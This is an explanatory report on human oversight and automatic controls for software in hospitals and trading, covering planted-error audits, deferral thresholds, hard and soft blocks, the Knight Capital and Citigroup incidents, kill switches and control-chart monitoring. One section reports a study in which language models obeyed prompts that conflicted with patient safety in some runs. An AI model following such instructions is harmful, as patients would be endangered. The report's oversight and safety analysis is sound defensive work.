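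Reliable results need a surprising number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches about half of them, estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96 planted errors

If one alert in 50 is planted, a reviewer who handles 180 alerts a day sees three or four planted alerts daily, and the test takes almost four weeks. Small samples can mislead, because a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 planted alerts could still be missing as many as 14% in the long run.

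Planting errors might also improve vigilance. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a few extra errors could keep a reviewer alert. The physician trials above planted errors to measure automation bias, but neither tested whether repeated planting reduces it. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like and search for those, which would raise their test scores without improving their real work. Planted errors should therefore resemble faults the pipeline has produced, including results filed under the wrong patient and alerts that failed to appear.

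In a hospital, errors planted to test reviewers must never reach a patient. The hospital can safely plant them in copies of past cases in a training environment, though reviewers may behave differently when they know it is a test. If it plants them in live work, software has to withdraw each error as soon as the reviewer responds, and block any order that depends on it if the reviewer doesn't respond. Testing is easier for a trading firm, which can place fake orders in the approval queue and block them from reaching the exchange.

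### Letting the model pass on uncertain cases

In deferral, the model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. This lets people spend their time on fewer cases, provided the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

The threshold should depend on the cost of review and the cost of an error. Let c be the model's chance of being right in a particular case, h the reviewer's error rate on such cases, R the cost of one review, and L the cost of one error. Leaving the case to the model costs (1 − c)L on average, while passing it on costs R + hL. The model should therefore keep the case only if:

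c ≥ 1 − h − R ÷ L

Suppose a review takes five minutes, the hospital would spend 100 minutes of staff time to prevent one error, and reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases. The threshold is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 90%. For an error serious enough that the hospital would spend 1,000 minutes to prevent it, the threshold rises to 94.5%. A poor reviewer lowers the threshold, because sending cases to someone who is often wrong prevents few errors. A team should measure h, the reviewers' error rate, on deferred cases, because these tend to be difficult and an average over all cases will be too low.

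Breast screening offers the best evidence for something close to deferral. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram and sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with this system and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Sánchez. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk ones.

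Deferring low-confidence cases to staff does not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the model keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and is right in 97% of them, no reviewer sees the 24 it gets wrong. Raising the confidence threshold sends more cases to staff, but it will not catch an error made with 99% confidence. Bad input data often cause such errors. For example, a lactate result filed under the wrong patient does not lower the model's confidence. Confident errors can also occur when a patient group or market condition was missing from the training data, because many models give high-confidence answers far outside that data.

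Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases provides some protection. If staff review 40 of the 800, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 24 errors. They will miss most of the errors, but over several weeks they can learn whether the confident group is as accurate as the model's confidence scores indicate.

Deferral also makes the workload less predictable. A new scanner or a market shock can make the model uncertain about many cases at once, so the queue grows just when staff are busiest. The hospital or firm has to decide beforehand what happens to a deferred case that nobody has time to review. The safe default in trading is usually to send no order, but in medicine doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice, so an unreviewed case needs to go to a second person after a set time.

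### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

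These duties cover three of the four conditions for useful review fairly well, but they cover time less well because the Act sets no minimum per case. The Act scales oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and does not require approval of every action. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Sánchez objects that rules of this kind treat oversight as a procedure, which someone can satisfy by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The trial in Pakistan supports the objection, because its physicians had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still followed errors. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives hospitals time to measure their reviewers' performance before the duties apply.

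In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some CDS software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. The FDA's guidance on the exemption asks developers to explain the software's purpose, inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language.

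Under the guidance, software for time-critical decisions generally remains a device, because the FDA reasons that a clinician making such a decision is unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The 2022 version gave the example of an alarm for sepsis or stroke. A January 2026 revision relaxed other parts of the policy. For instance, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

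The US test is based on what the software allows a clinician to do, so a vendor can pass it without showing that clinicians check the software's output. A product that displays its full reasoning may qualify even if doctors have only 15 seconds to read it. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore time its own staff on real cases, including some with wrong recommendations, before counting their review as a safeguard.

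## Setting automatic limits and a way to stop

When software acts faster than anyone can review it, the damage from an error depends on limits chosen in advance and on how quickly something stops the software. A simple product gives its size:

exposure = rate of action × time until stopped × harm per action

Knight Capital's router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. That is about 1,480 trades a second, with an average loss of $115 each:

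1,480 × 2,700 × $115 ≈ $460 million

Knight could not know its final loss while the router was running, but it could have measured its positions. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second and reached $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. If Knight had linked the $2 million limit on its holding account to order entry, the router would have reached the limit within a second at that average rate. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would be $140,000.

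Trading may have been uneven around the average, and the account also held positions from other sources. An automatic $2 million limit might therefore have stopped trading on ordinary days. Knight would have had to record the account's normal range for a few weeks and choose a limit above it. Even a limit of $50 million would have stopped the router in about 20 seconds.

People cannot match that speed. EU standards require a trading firm's monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, positions would have grown by $12 million before the alert appeared, and by another $150 million if someone took a minute to respond.

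In a hospital, the rate of actions is usually low, but an error may last for months and a single action can kill. So a cap on each action, such as a maximum dose, tends to matter more than a cap on the total.

### What each control catches and misses

| Pre-trade control | What it blocks | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market | The wrong number of shares at a normal price |
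| Maximum order size or value | One very large order | Thousands of small orders |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes or cancellations in a short time | A few enormous orders |
| Duplicate check | An order that repeats a recent one | Repeated orders that differ slightly |
| Firm-wide capital limit | An order that would take the firm's total exposure too high | A costly error that stays within the limit |
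| Comparison of a router's output with its input | More shares leaving the router than customers ordered | A mistake in the customer's original order |

A price collar is weaker if it follows the market price, because a faulty algorithm can move that price. Ten purchases that each push the price up by 1% raise it by more than 10% in total, although every order is close to the last traded price. A second collar, measured from the price at the start of the hour, would catch this. Size limits also need a reference point, because an order for 50,000 shares is routine in a large company but may exceed a whole day's trading in a small one. Many firms therefore also compare each order with the stock's average daily volume.

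Duplicate checks work poorly on child orders, because a healthy execution algorithm may send hundreds of identical ones. Comparing a router's output with its input is more reliable:

shares already bought + shares in open child orders ≤ shares in the parent order

Suppose the pension fund wants 500,000 shares, and the algorithm has bought 480,000 and has open orders for 15,000. The next child order can then be for at most 5,000. This check must count purchases from the exchange's reports, because a check that relied on the router's own counter would fail whenever that counter failed, as Knight's did.

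The firm's capital limit should also include open orders. The SEC found that the position limits of some Knight trading groups excluded them. Under a $10 million limit of this kind, a group holding $9 million of shares could have another $5 million of orders waiting in the market and end up with $14 million.

### What US and EU rules require

The main US rule is the SEC's market access rule of 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders outside suitable price or size limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer cannot loosen them. It must review them at least once a year,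 and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule lets each broker set the actual figures.

Knight had gone through most of these steps. Before the rule took effect in 2011, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that the controls worked as intended, and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that nobody noticed. A more useful review starts from possible failures. If Knight's staff had asked what would stop a router that kept buying after filling an order, they would have found that no automatic control would stop it.

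The EU's RTS 6 is more specific about the controls. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, in the version published for the UK, requires price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and message limits. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

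After share prices in the Nordic countries briefly crashed in May 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms applied these controls. Most firms had them, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore describes in more detail what supervisors should expect. Firms should apply limits to the parent order, to each child order, and to the running total of child orders. These limits keep an algorithm stuck in a loop from exceeding the original order, a failure almost identical to Knight's. Firms should also test their controls before use, after major changes, and after any incident that casts doubt on them, and should record how often each one is triggered.

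MiFID II and RTS 6 do not specifically address AI, but ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design pre-trade controls, even if conventional software turns those signals into orders. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, though CMS notes that this may not be possible with many AI tools.

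A cap on order value works the same way whether a fixed schedule or a neural network produced the order. Choosing the cap is difficult because firms usually base it on past trading, and a retrained model may begin to trade stocks or quantities that the past data don't cover.

### Citigroup's basket of 2 May 2022

The Nordic crash began with a typing error in London. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the order system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

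Most of what is known comes from two settlements, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The two regulators fined Citigroup's London firm a total of about £62 million.

The trader did check the total before going on. The field they looked at normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price, but a data feed was unavailable and the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. If the system had left the field blank when the price was missing, the trader would have had a reason to look at the others.

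A pop-up window then showed 711 messages, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the messages were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, warnings that a trader can dismiss. One soft block was for the basket's total value, but because of the missing price, its message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" instead of giving the amount. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling. A final window then showed the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

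| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold, mostly small parts of the orders above | – | $1.4 billion |

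The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value, and the soft blocks stopped none of it. But the hard blocks applied only to individual stocks, with limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares each, so hundreds of smaller orders could pass. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled the whole order.

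The remaining orders went to an algorithm that spread its sales over the day. This held the rate to about $1.7 million a second and gave other controls time to suspend most of the orders. One of these controls suspended an order if the stock's price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. If the temporary change had been set to expire automatically, the threshold would have returned to 5%.

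Staff who were supposed to watch the trading did not stop it. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were telephoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trading ended.

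The trader found the error at 9:07, about ten minutes after the sales began, when a risk system showed that Citigroup had sold $800 million more than it held. The trader had expected it to own more than $1 billion. The trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, after several attempts. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

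Within two weeks, Citigroup cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for a basket. These limits would have stopped the order of 2 May, but they could still let through a $58 million basket entered as $2.9 billion, 50 times its intended size. A limit based on the desk's usual basket size would catch smaller mistakes but would need more exceptions.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. If the firm had sent an unrealistically large basket through a test copy of the whole chain, it could have found that no hard block applied to the basket's total.

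### When a hard block does harm

A hard limit had already contributed to a loss at Citigroup. In May 2018, a client was moving 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only that the buy order had been rejected. They split it into two orders, and one of these, for 2 million shares, reached the exchange before the closing auction ended. Without the matching sale, it pushed the price up. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

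The limit had worked correctly on each order, but the client's trade was safe only if both orders went through. The monitoring software did not link the two, so staff could not see that they were related. A firm that trades paired orders needs a control that blocks or releases both orders at once.

In medicine, wrongly blocking an order can delay treatment. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that randomised 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia to either an alert or the hospitals' usual practice. The alert made it very difficult to order warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding.

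Clinicians who got the near-hard stop dropped the second drug after 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed the antibiotic for two patients who needed it and warfarin for two others. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it cannot show whether the alert did more good than harm. It does show that a generally risky drug combination can still be right for a particular patient.

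Warnings that clinicians can override cause less delay but also change fewer prescriptions. In a related trial by the same group, on warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers, an alert that required a response did no better than a passive one. Clinicians dropped the second drug after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones.

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot trial of overridable alerts for two newer blood thinners at the University of Michigan. Prescribers changed the prescription in 34% of 243 cases. The trial had no control group, so some prescribers might have corrected the dose without an alert. In 16 cases (6.6%), the alert was false because the software could not interpret part of the dose that had been typed as ordinary text, such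 as "take a half-tablet twice daily". With the same fault, a block that prescribers could not override would have delayed those prescriptions for drugs that prevent strokes.

The choice between a warning and a hard block depends on four quantities. Let q be the share of flagged orders that are wrong, w the share of those wrong orders that a warning would stop, E the cost of an error, and D the cost of blocking a good order. A hard block does better than a warning if:

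q(1 − w)E > (1 − q)D

Suppose a warning stops a third of wrong orders. If half of all flagged orders are wrong, then for every 100 flagged orders, a hard block prevents 33 more errors than a warning but also stops 50 good orders. The block is worth using only if an error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If 99% of flagged orders are wrong, as is likely for a basket thousands of times larger than usual, the block prevents 66 more errors and stops one good order. This calculation assumes that people always override a mistaken warning and never get around a hard block, so a team should check both assumptions against its own records.

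ESMA requires hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones at lower thresholds. A trader should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order, or override it with a colleague's consent. Any change to its settings should involve the risk management and compliance functions. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to continue, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader would have had to type a 12-digit number if the system had asked for the total. The painkiller trial suggests that requiring a response is not enough by itself, so the response should make the person check the figure most likely to be wrong.

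A hard block also needs an override that works in time. RTS 6 provides one through the risk function. A hospital could let a pharmacist release a blocked prescription by telephone, provided that a pharmacist with the authority to do so is available at any hour.

### Reminders for language models

A language model's prompt can also include a warning. Market Business News reports on a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 openly available models prepared instructions that conflicted with patient safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, the prompt included a brief reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it seemed unsafe.

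The reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. They are easy to add and worth using, but about six in ten of the harmful choices remained. In a pipeline, a reminder works like a soft block, because the model can still choose the harmful action.

Of the study's 601 cases, 501 were variations on 50 invented templates and 100 came from a database of real hospital patients. The researchers repeated these cases under different conditions to produce more than 10 million answers, so the answers mainly show how the models respond to these cases, not how often such cases arise. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and do not estimate the risk in working hospitals.

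The models' answers also varied between identical runs. In 80.4% of sets of ten runs, the type of answer stayed the same. In the other sets it changed, sometimes between safe and harmful. A hospital therefore learns little from testing a dangerous instruction once and getting a safe answer. If a model makes the harmful choice in 10% of runs, ten tests will all look safe about 35% of the time.

A hospital should therefore put firm limits in ordinary code outside the model. For example, a separate program could reject any dose the model proposes that is above the maximum for that drug and patient, whatever instructions the model had received. The program would not catch a wrong drug at an acceptable dose, so the reminder remains useful for errors that no simple rule describes.

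### Kill switches and who may use them

A kill switch stops one system or firm from acting and, in trading, cancels its open orders. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so they can stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running. The FCA's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires trading venues to have policies on their members' duty to operate a kill switch.

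A firm also has to decide in advance when to shut a system down. Knight had no procedure for halting its router if the router behaved strangely, although one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. Knight's technology team searched for the fault while trading continued, and the SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

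The fault cost about $10 million a minute on average, so every ten minutes spent looking for the cause while the system ran cost about $100 million. If disconnecting for ten minutes would have cost $500,000 in lost business, it was worth doing once the chance of a serious fault exceeded 0.5%. Staff should therefore be able to stop a fast system on suspicion and look for the cause afterwards.

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, and doubts that an IT department has enough authority to challenge a trader. A trader may also hesitate to stop a profitable strategy or draw attention to a mistake. A sensible rule would therefore let anyone on monitoring duty stop the system without permission, and require two people to restart it. The firm should not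 penalise staff for a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary, or they will wait longer next time.

If an outside company runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the trading firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A hospital needs the same right in its contracts. If a vendor's update makes a sepsis model page nurses about every patient, the hospital should be able to suspend the model without waiting for the vendor.

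The switch should not depend on the system it stops. An overloaded order router may be slow to process a command to cancel its orders, so a firm needs a second way to cancel them, such as a separate connection to the exchange or a telephone number that staff have tested. Any automatic trigger should also use data from outside the router. A trigger based on Knight's overloaded monitoring tool, for example, would have fired late.

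### What must be ready before the stop

Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still held unwanted positions whose value changed with market prices. *Resilience of Trading Systems* therefore requires firms to have arrangements for managing open orders and positions after a shutdown, and to make sure the shutdown itself does not disrupt the market. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year.

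A stop can increase a firm's risk. Suppose a strategy buys $20 million of shares and sells $20 million of futures to protect against a fall in the market. If the firm stops the strategy after the purchase but before the sale, the firm has an unprotected $20 million position. It then needs someone who can sell the futures by hand, or a simple backup program that can only reduce positions. That person also needs an accurate list of what the firm owns, which should come from the exchange or the clearing house because the faulty system's records may be wrong.

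The firm also has obligations to customers. If it stops an algorithm that has bought 300,000 of the 500,000 shares the pension fund ordered, a trader has to tell the fund and agree with it on how to buy the remaining 200,000. Without a plan for this, staff will be under pressure to restart the algorithm before they understand the fault.

In a hospital, the right fallback depends on what the software was doing. Switching off a duplicate reminder may require nothing else. If a sepsis alert has replaced nurses' regular checks, the hospital has to restore those checks when it switches the alert off. Nurses need to know which patients to examine, how often, and which readings should prompt a call to a doctor. Stopping completely may be the worst option for software that controls treatment. For instance, a patient with type 1 diabetes still needs insulin when an automated pump's sensor fails, so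 the pump can return to a preset basal rate.

A partial stop is often enough. If a dosing program gives wrong suggestions for children, the hospital can disable it for children and keep it for adults, as long as staff know the fault is limited to children. The hospital can also switch software from acting to advising. For example, software that reorders a radiologist's list could show its ranking while the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival. The hospital should decide on these options before an incident, because a team that can only shut down the whole tool may leave it running despite the fault to avoid losing the functions that still work.

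When the whole record system goes down, staff need paper order forms, recent printed lists of patients' drugs and allergies, and a way for the laboratory to telephone urgent results. These procedures fail if nobody has practised them. A nurse who has always used electronic prescriptions may not know where the forms are or how to check a dose without the software. A drill on one ward, especially one that includes a night shift with fewer staff, can reveal such gaps without stopping the system elsewhere.

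Restarting can introduce new errors. Staff may enter the same paper order twice, or record a blood result with the time they typed it instead of the time the sample was taken. The hospital should complete the records before it switches alerts and dosing tools back on. Otherwise the software may recommend a drug that a nurse gave an hour earlier and wrote down on paper.

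## Monitoring a running system and learning from failures

A hospital can switch off a faulty alert only after somebody notices the fault, and at Brigham nobody noticed the fault in the thyroid reminder for 39 months. Monitoring is meant to shorten this delay. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Gena Lawday, the chief quality officer of a Virginia hospital group, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* that most organisations may have no defined owner for monitoring AI, although they have one for drugs and equipment.

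### What to watch first

| Signal | Usual delay | Hospital example | Trading example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Seconds to hours | Share of patients with a lactate result, and its age | Missing or frozen prices |
| Outputs | Minutes to a day | Alerts per 100 patients | Shares ordered for each customer order |
| Human responses | Days to weeks | Overrides, and the reasons staff type | Algorithms that traders pause by hand |
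| Outcomes | Days to years in medicine, often the same day in trading | Whether flagged patients had sepsis | Price paid compared with the market |

Monitoring starts with the model's inputs because staff can check them before they know whether a prediction was right. If a laboratory renames its lactate test, the share of patients with a lactate result may fall from 40% to zero within hours, while the sepsis model keeps producing scores. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, advise hospitals to monitor most closely the inputs that most affect the model's predictions.

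A model's inputs can change without making it less accurate. A ward may admit more elderly patients, for example, and the model may still rank them as well as before. But if doctors begin to treat low blood pressure differently, the same reading can imply a different risk, and the model can become less accurate even though the readings look normal. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a loss of accuracy.

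Counts of outputs reveal faults that arise after the data have arrived, such as a bad edit to an alert rule. Overrides also reflect the judgement of people who know the patient, so a jump in the override rate from 60% to 95% in a week should be investigated. Outcomes are the most important measure but usually arrive last, so Feng and colleagues suggest using a faster substitute where one exists. For a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, a hospital could check how well it predicts survival at five days and treat a drop as an early warning.

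### A control chart for daily alerts

The number of alerts varies from day to day even when nothing is wrong, which quality control specialists call common-cause variation. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change in the system. A control chart separates the two by plotting a measure over time with limits around its normal range. A value outside the limits prompts an investigation.

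Suppose an alert has fired 40 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average:

40 − 3 × 7 = 19 and 40 + 3 × 7 = 61

If an edit stops the rule from firing, the next full day's count is 0 and the chart signals immediately. Brigham's lead-screening alert was missing for 850 days, and a chart like this would have exposed the fault within days.

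A partial fault is harder to catch. If some wards switch to a new test code and the alert misses about a quarter of its patients, the count falls to around 30, well inside the limits. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, catches this by adding up small shortfalls:

new total = old total + 36.5 − today's count (or 0 if the result is negative)

The 36.5 is half a standard deviation below the average, so the total mostly stays near zero on ordinary days. A common alarm level is five standard deviations, which is 35 here.

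| Day after the fault | Alerts | Outside 19–61? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | No | 5.5 |
| 2 | 28 | No | 14 |
| 3 | 33 | No | 17.5 |
| 4 | 27 | No | 27 |
| 5 | 30 | No | 33.5 |
| 6 | 29 | No | 41 (alarm) |

*Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* adapts the same method to prescribing in the English health service because the method can detect small, lasting changes that a standard chart misses.

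The choice of baseline also affects which faults a chart can detect. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics*, a study of radiotherapy machines, calculates the average and standard deviation from the previous 45 days, excluding the current day so that a fault cannot widen the limits used to detect it. In that study, windows shorter than 30 days gave unstable baselines, and windows longer than 60 days were less sensitive to lasting changes. But a moving baseline also adapts to faults that persist. If a rule stops firing and nobody acts, its average will be zero after 45 days and the chart will no longer flag the silence. A slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert can also lower the baseline. A hospital can guard against both problems by keeping a fixed reference, such as the same month last year, and by leaving each alarm open until somebody has explained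 it.

Rare alerts need to be counted over longer periods. An alert that fires an average of four times a day with a standard deviation of 2 has a lower limit of −2, so even a day with no alerts would not cross it. The weekly total averages 28 with a standard deviation of about 5.3, which puts the limit at 12, so a week with no alerts would fall below it.

Charts produce false alarms as well. If counts follow a bell curve, about one in 370 falls outside three standard deviations by chance, so a hospital that charts 200 alerts every day would get about 200 false alarms a year. With limits at four standard deviations, it would get about five, and the chart for the alert in the example would still signal on the first silent day because its lower limit would be 12. Real counts also vary with weekends and flu seasons, so a team has to allow for those first.

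Charts of this kind cannot catch a rule that is consistently wrong, because they compare the rule only with its own past. If a rule has always counted glaucoma eye drops as a heart drug, its alert rate can stay constant even though it misses many heart patients. Somebody has to compare the alerts with an independent source to find such a fault. For example, an analyst could list all heart patients who take no beta-blocker by mouth and check whether the alert fired for them.

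The choice of statistical method may matter less than using one at all. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* describes an earlier comparison in which six methods all found the known malfunctions in four CDS systems. But known faults are easier to find than new ones, and a method that signaled constantly would pass the same test.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals during COVID-19

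In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the first version of Epic's sepsis model was sending too many alerts. The university paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. To check the nurses' impression, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts across four health systems, using a threshold score of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

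| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, patient numbers fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%, so the nurses were right about the volume of alerts. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more among smaller ones, so an average across hospitals would have been a poor guide to any one of them.

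Control limits based on the eight weeks before the first case would have been about 7.7% to 10.3% for the share of patients with an alert, and 794 to 1,047 for the daily number of alerts. The share would have crossed its limit one week after the first case, and the number of alerts three weeks after. The share crossed first because the number of patients fell before the number of alerts rose. A hospital needs both charts, since the share can show that the mix of patients has changed, and the number of alerts shows how much work they create.

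Neither chart shows whether the extra alerts were wrong. The increase could have come from more patients being dangerously ill, or from drift, which is a change over time in the data, or in what the data mean, that makes a model's outputs less accurate.

Part of the share rose because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left patients who were sicker on average. If the 3,525 patients who were no longer there would have triggered no alerts, the other 6,634 would have accounted for all 953 of the original alerts, a share of 14%. Cancelled surgery can therefore explain a rise from 9% to 14% at most. It cannot explain the 410 additional alerts a day, because removing patients does not create alerts.

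Those 410 alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died. They may also have been false, if the model mistook the fever and fast breathing of a viral infection for bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

A hospital could check whether it has more sick patients or the model has drifted by comparing patients with the same score before and after the change. If the share who went on to develop sepsis has fallen, the model has drifted. If it is unchanged, the hospital has more sick patients. Suppose 12% of patients at a given score had sepsis before the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6%, reviewers would need to read about 350 records from each period, which would take 58 hours in total at five minutes a record.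 Michigan could therefore reasonably pause the alerts before doing such a review. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may have been unsuitable, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

Drift is often much slower than this. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 to intensive care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in its original period. A change of that size, spread over nearly a decade, would not show up on a daily chart with a moving baseline.

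### Screening 1,500 alerts at Mayo Clinic

People who maintain established alert systems also need a way to decide which of their many alerts to examine. Al Wahsh and colleagues developed a three-step method for this at Mayo Clinic: screen, identify and correct.

The team first took an inventory of alerts in Mayo's record system. Between January and June 2023, the system generated 51 million alert events from about 3,125 distinct alerts. Most appeared passively or not at all. About 1,500 alerts were interruptive, meaning they broke into a clinician's work, and these accounted for 3.7 million events. The team screened the interruptive alerts in hospital care that users had overridden, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings.

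To identify the worst alerts, they ranked them by number of overrides and looked for any whose daily frequency had at least doubled or halved. They also broke the counts down by hospital, department and type of user. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had been stable throughout, and three had risen sharply. A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff then discussed why users ignored them.

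The most overridden alert reminded doctors that nobody had verified the drugs a patient took before admission. Users took no action on it in 99% of cases, and it accounted for 13% of overrides. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the medication list before the pharmacist finished checking it. Four of the eight stable alerts were there to meet regulatory requirements, so Mayo could not simply switch them off.

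The team investigated one of the three rising alerts in depth. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection, and it rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. The team learned from interviews that Mayo had just ended universal masking, that many nurses on the wards were new, and that the nurses thought the infection control team should handle the alert. The researchers recommended showing it only to that team, without interrupting anyone.

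Al Wahsh and colleagues screened about 1,500 alerts, singled out 11, and recommended a redesign for one. They do not say how many alerts were repaired. They describe the result as an improvement but report no override figures from after the change, and they call for research on the long-term effects. They also define a malfunction broadly, as an undesired output, which can include alerts that work exactly as designed.

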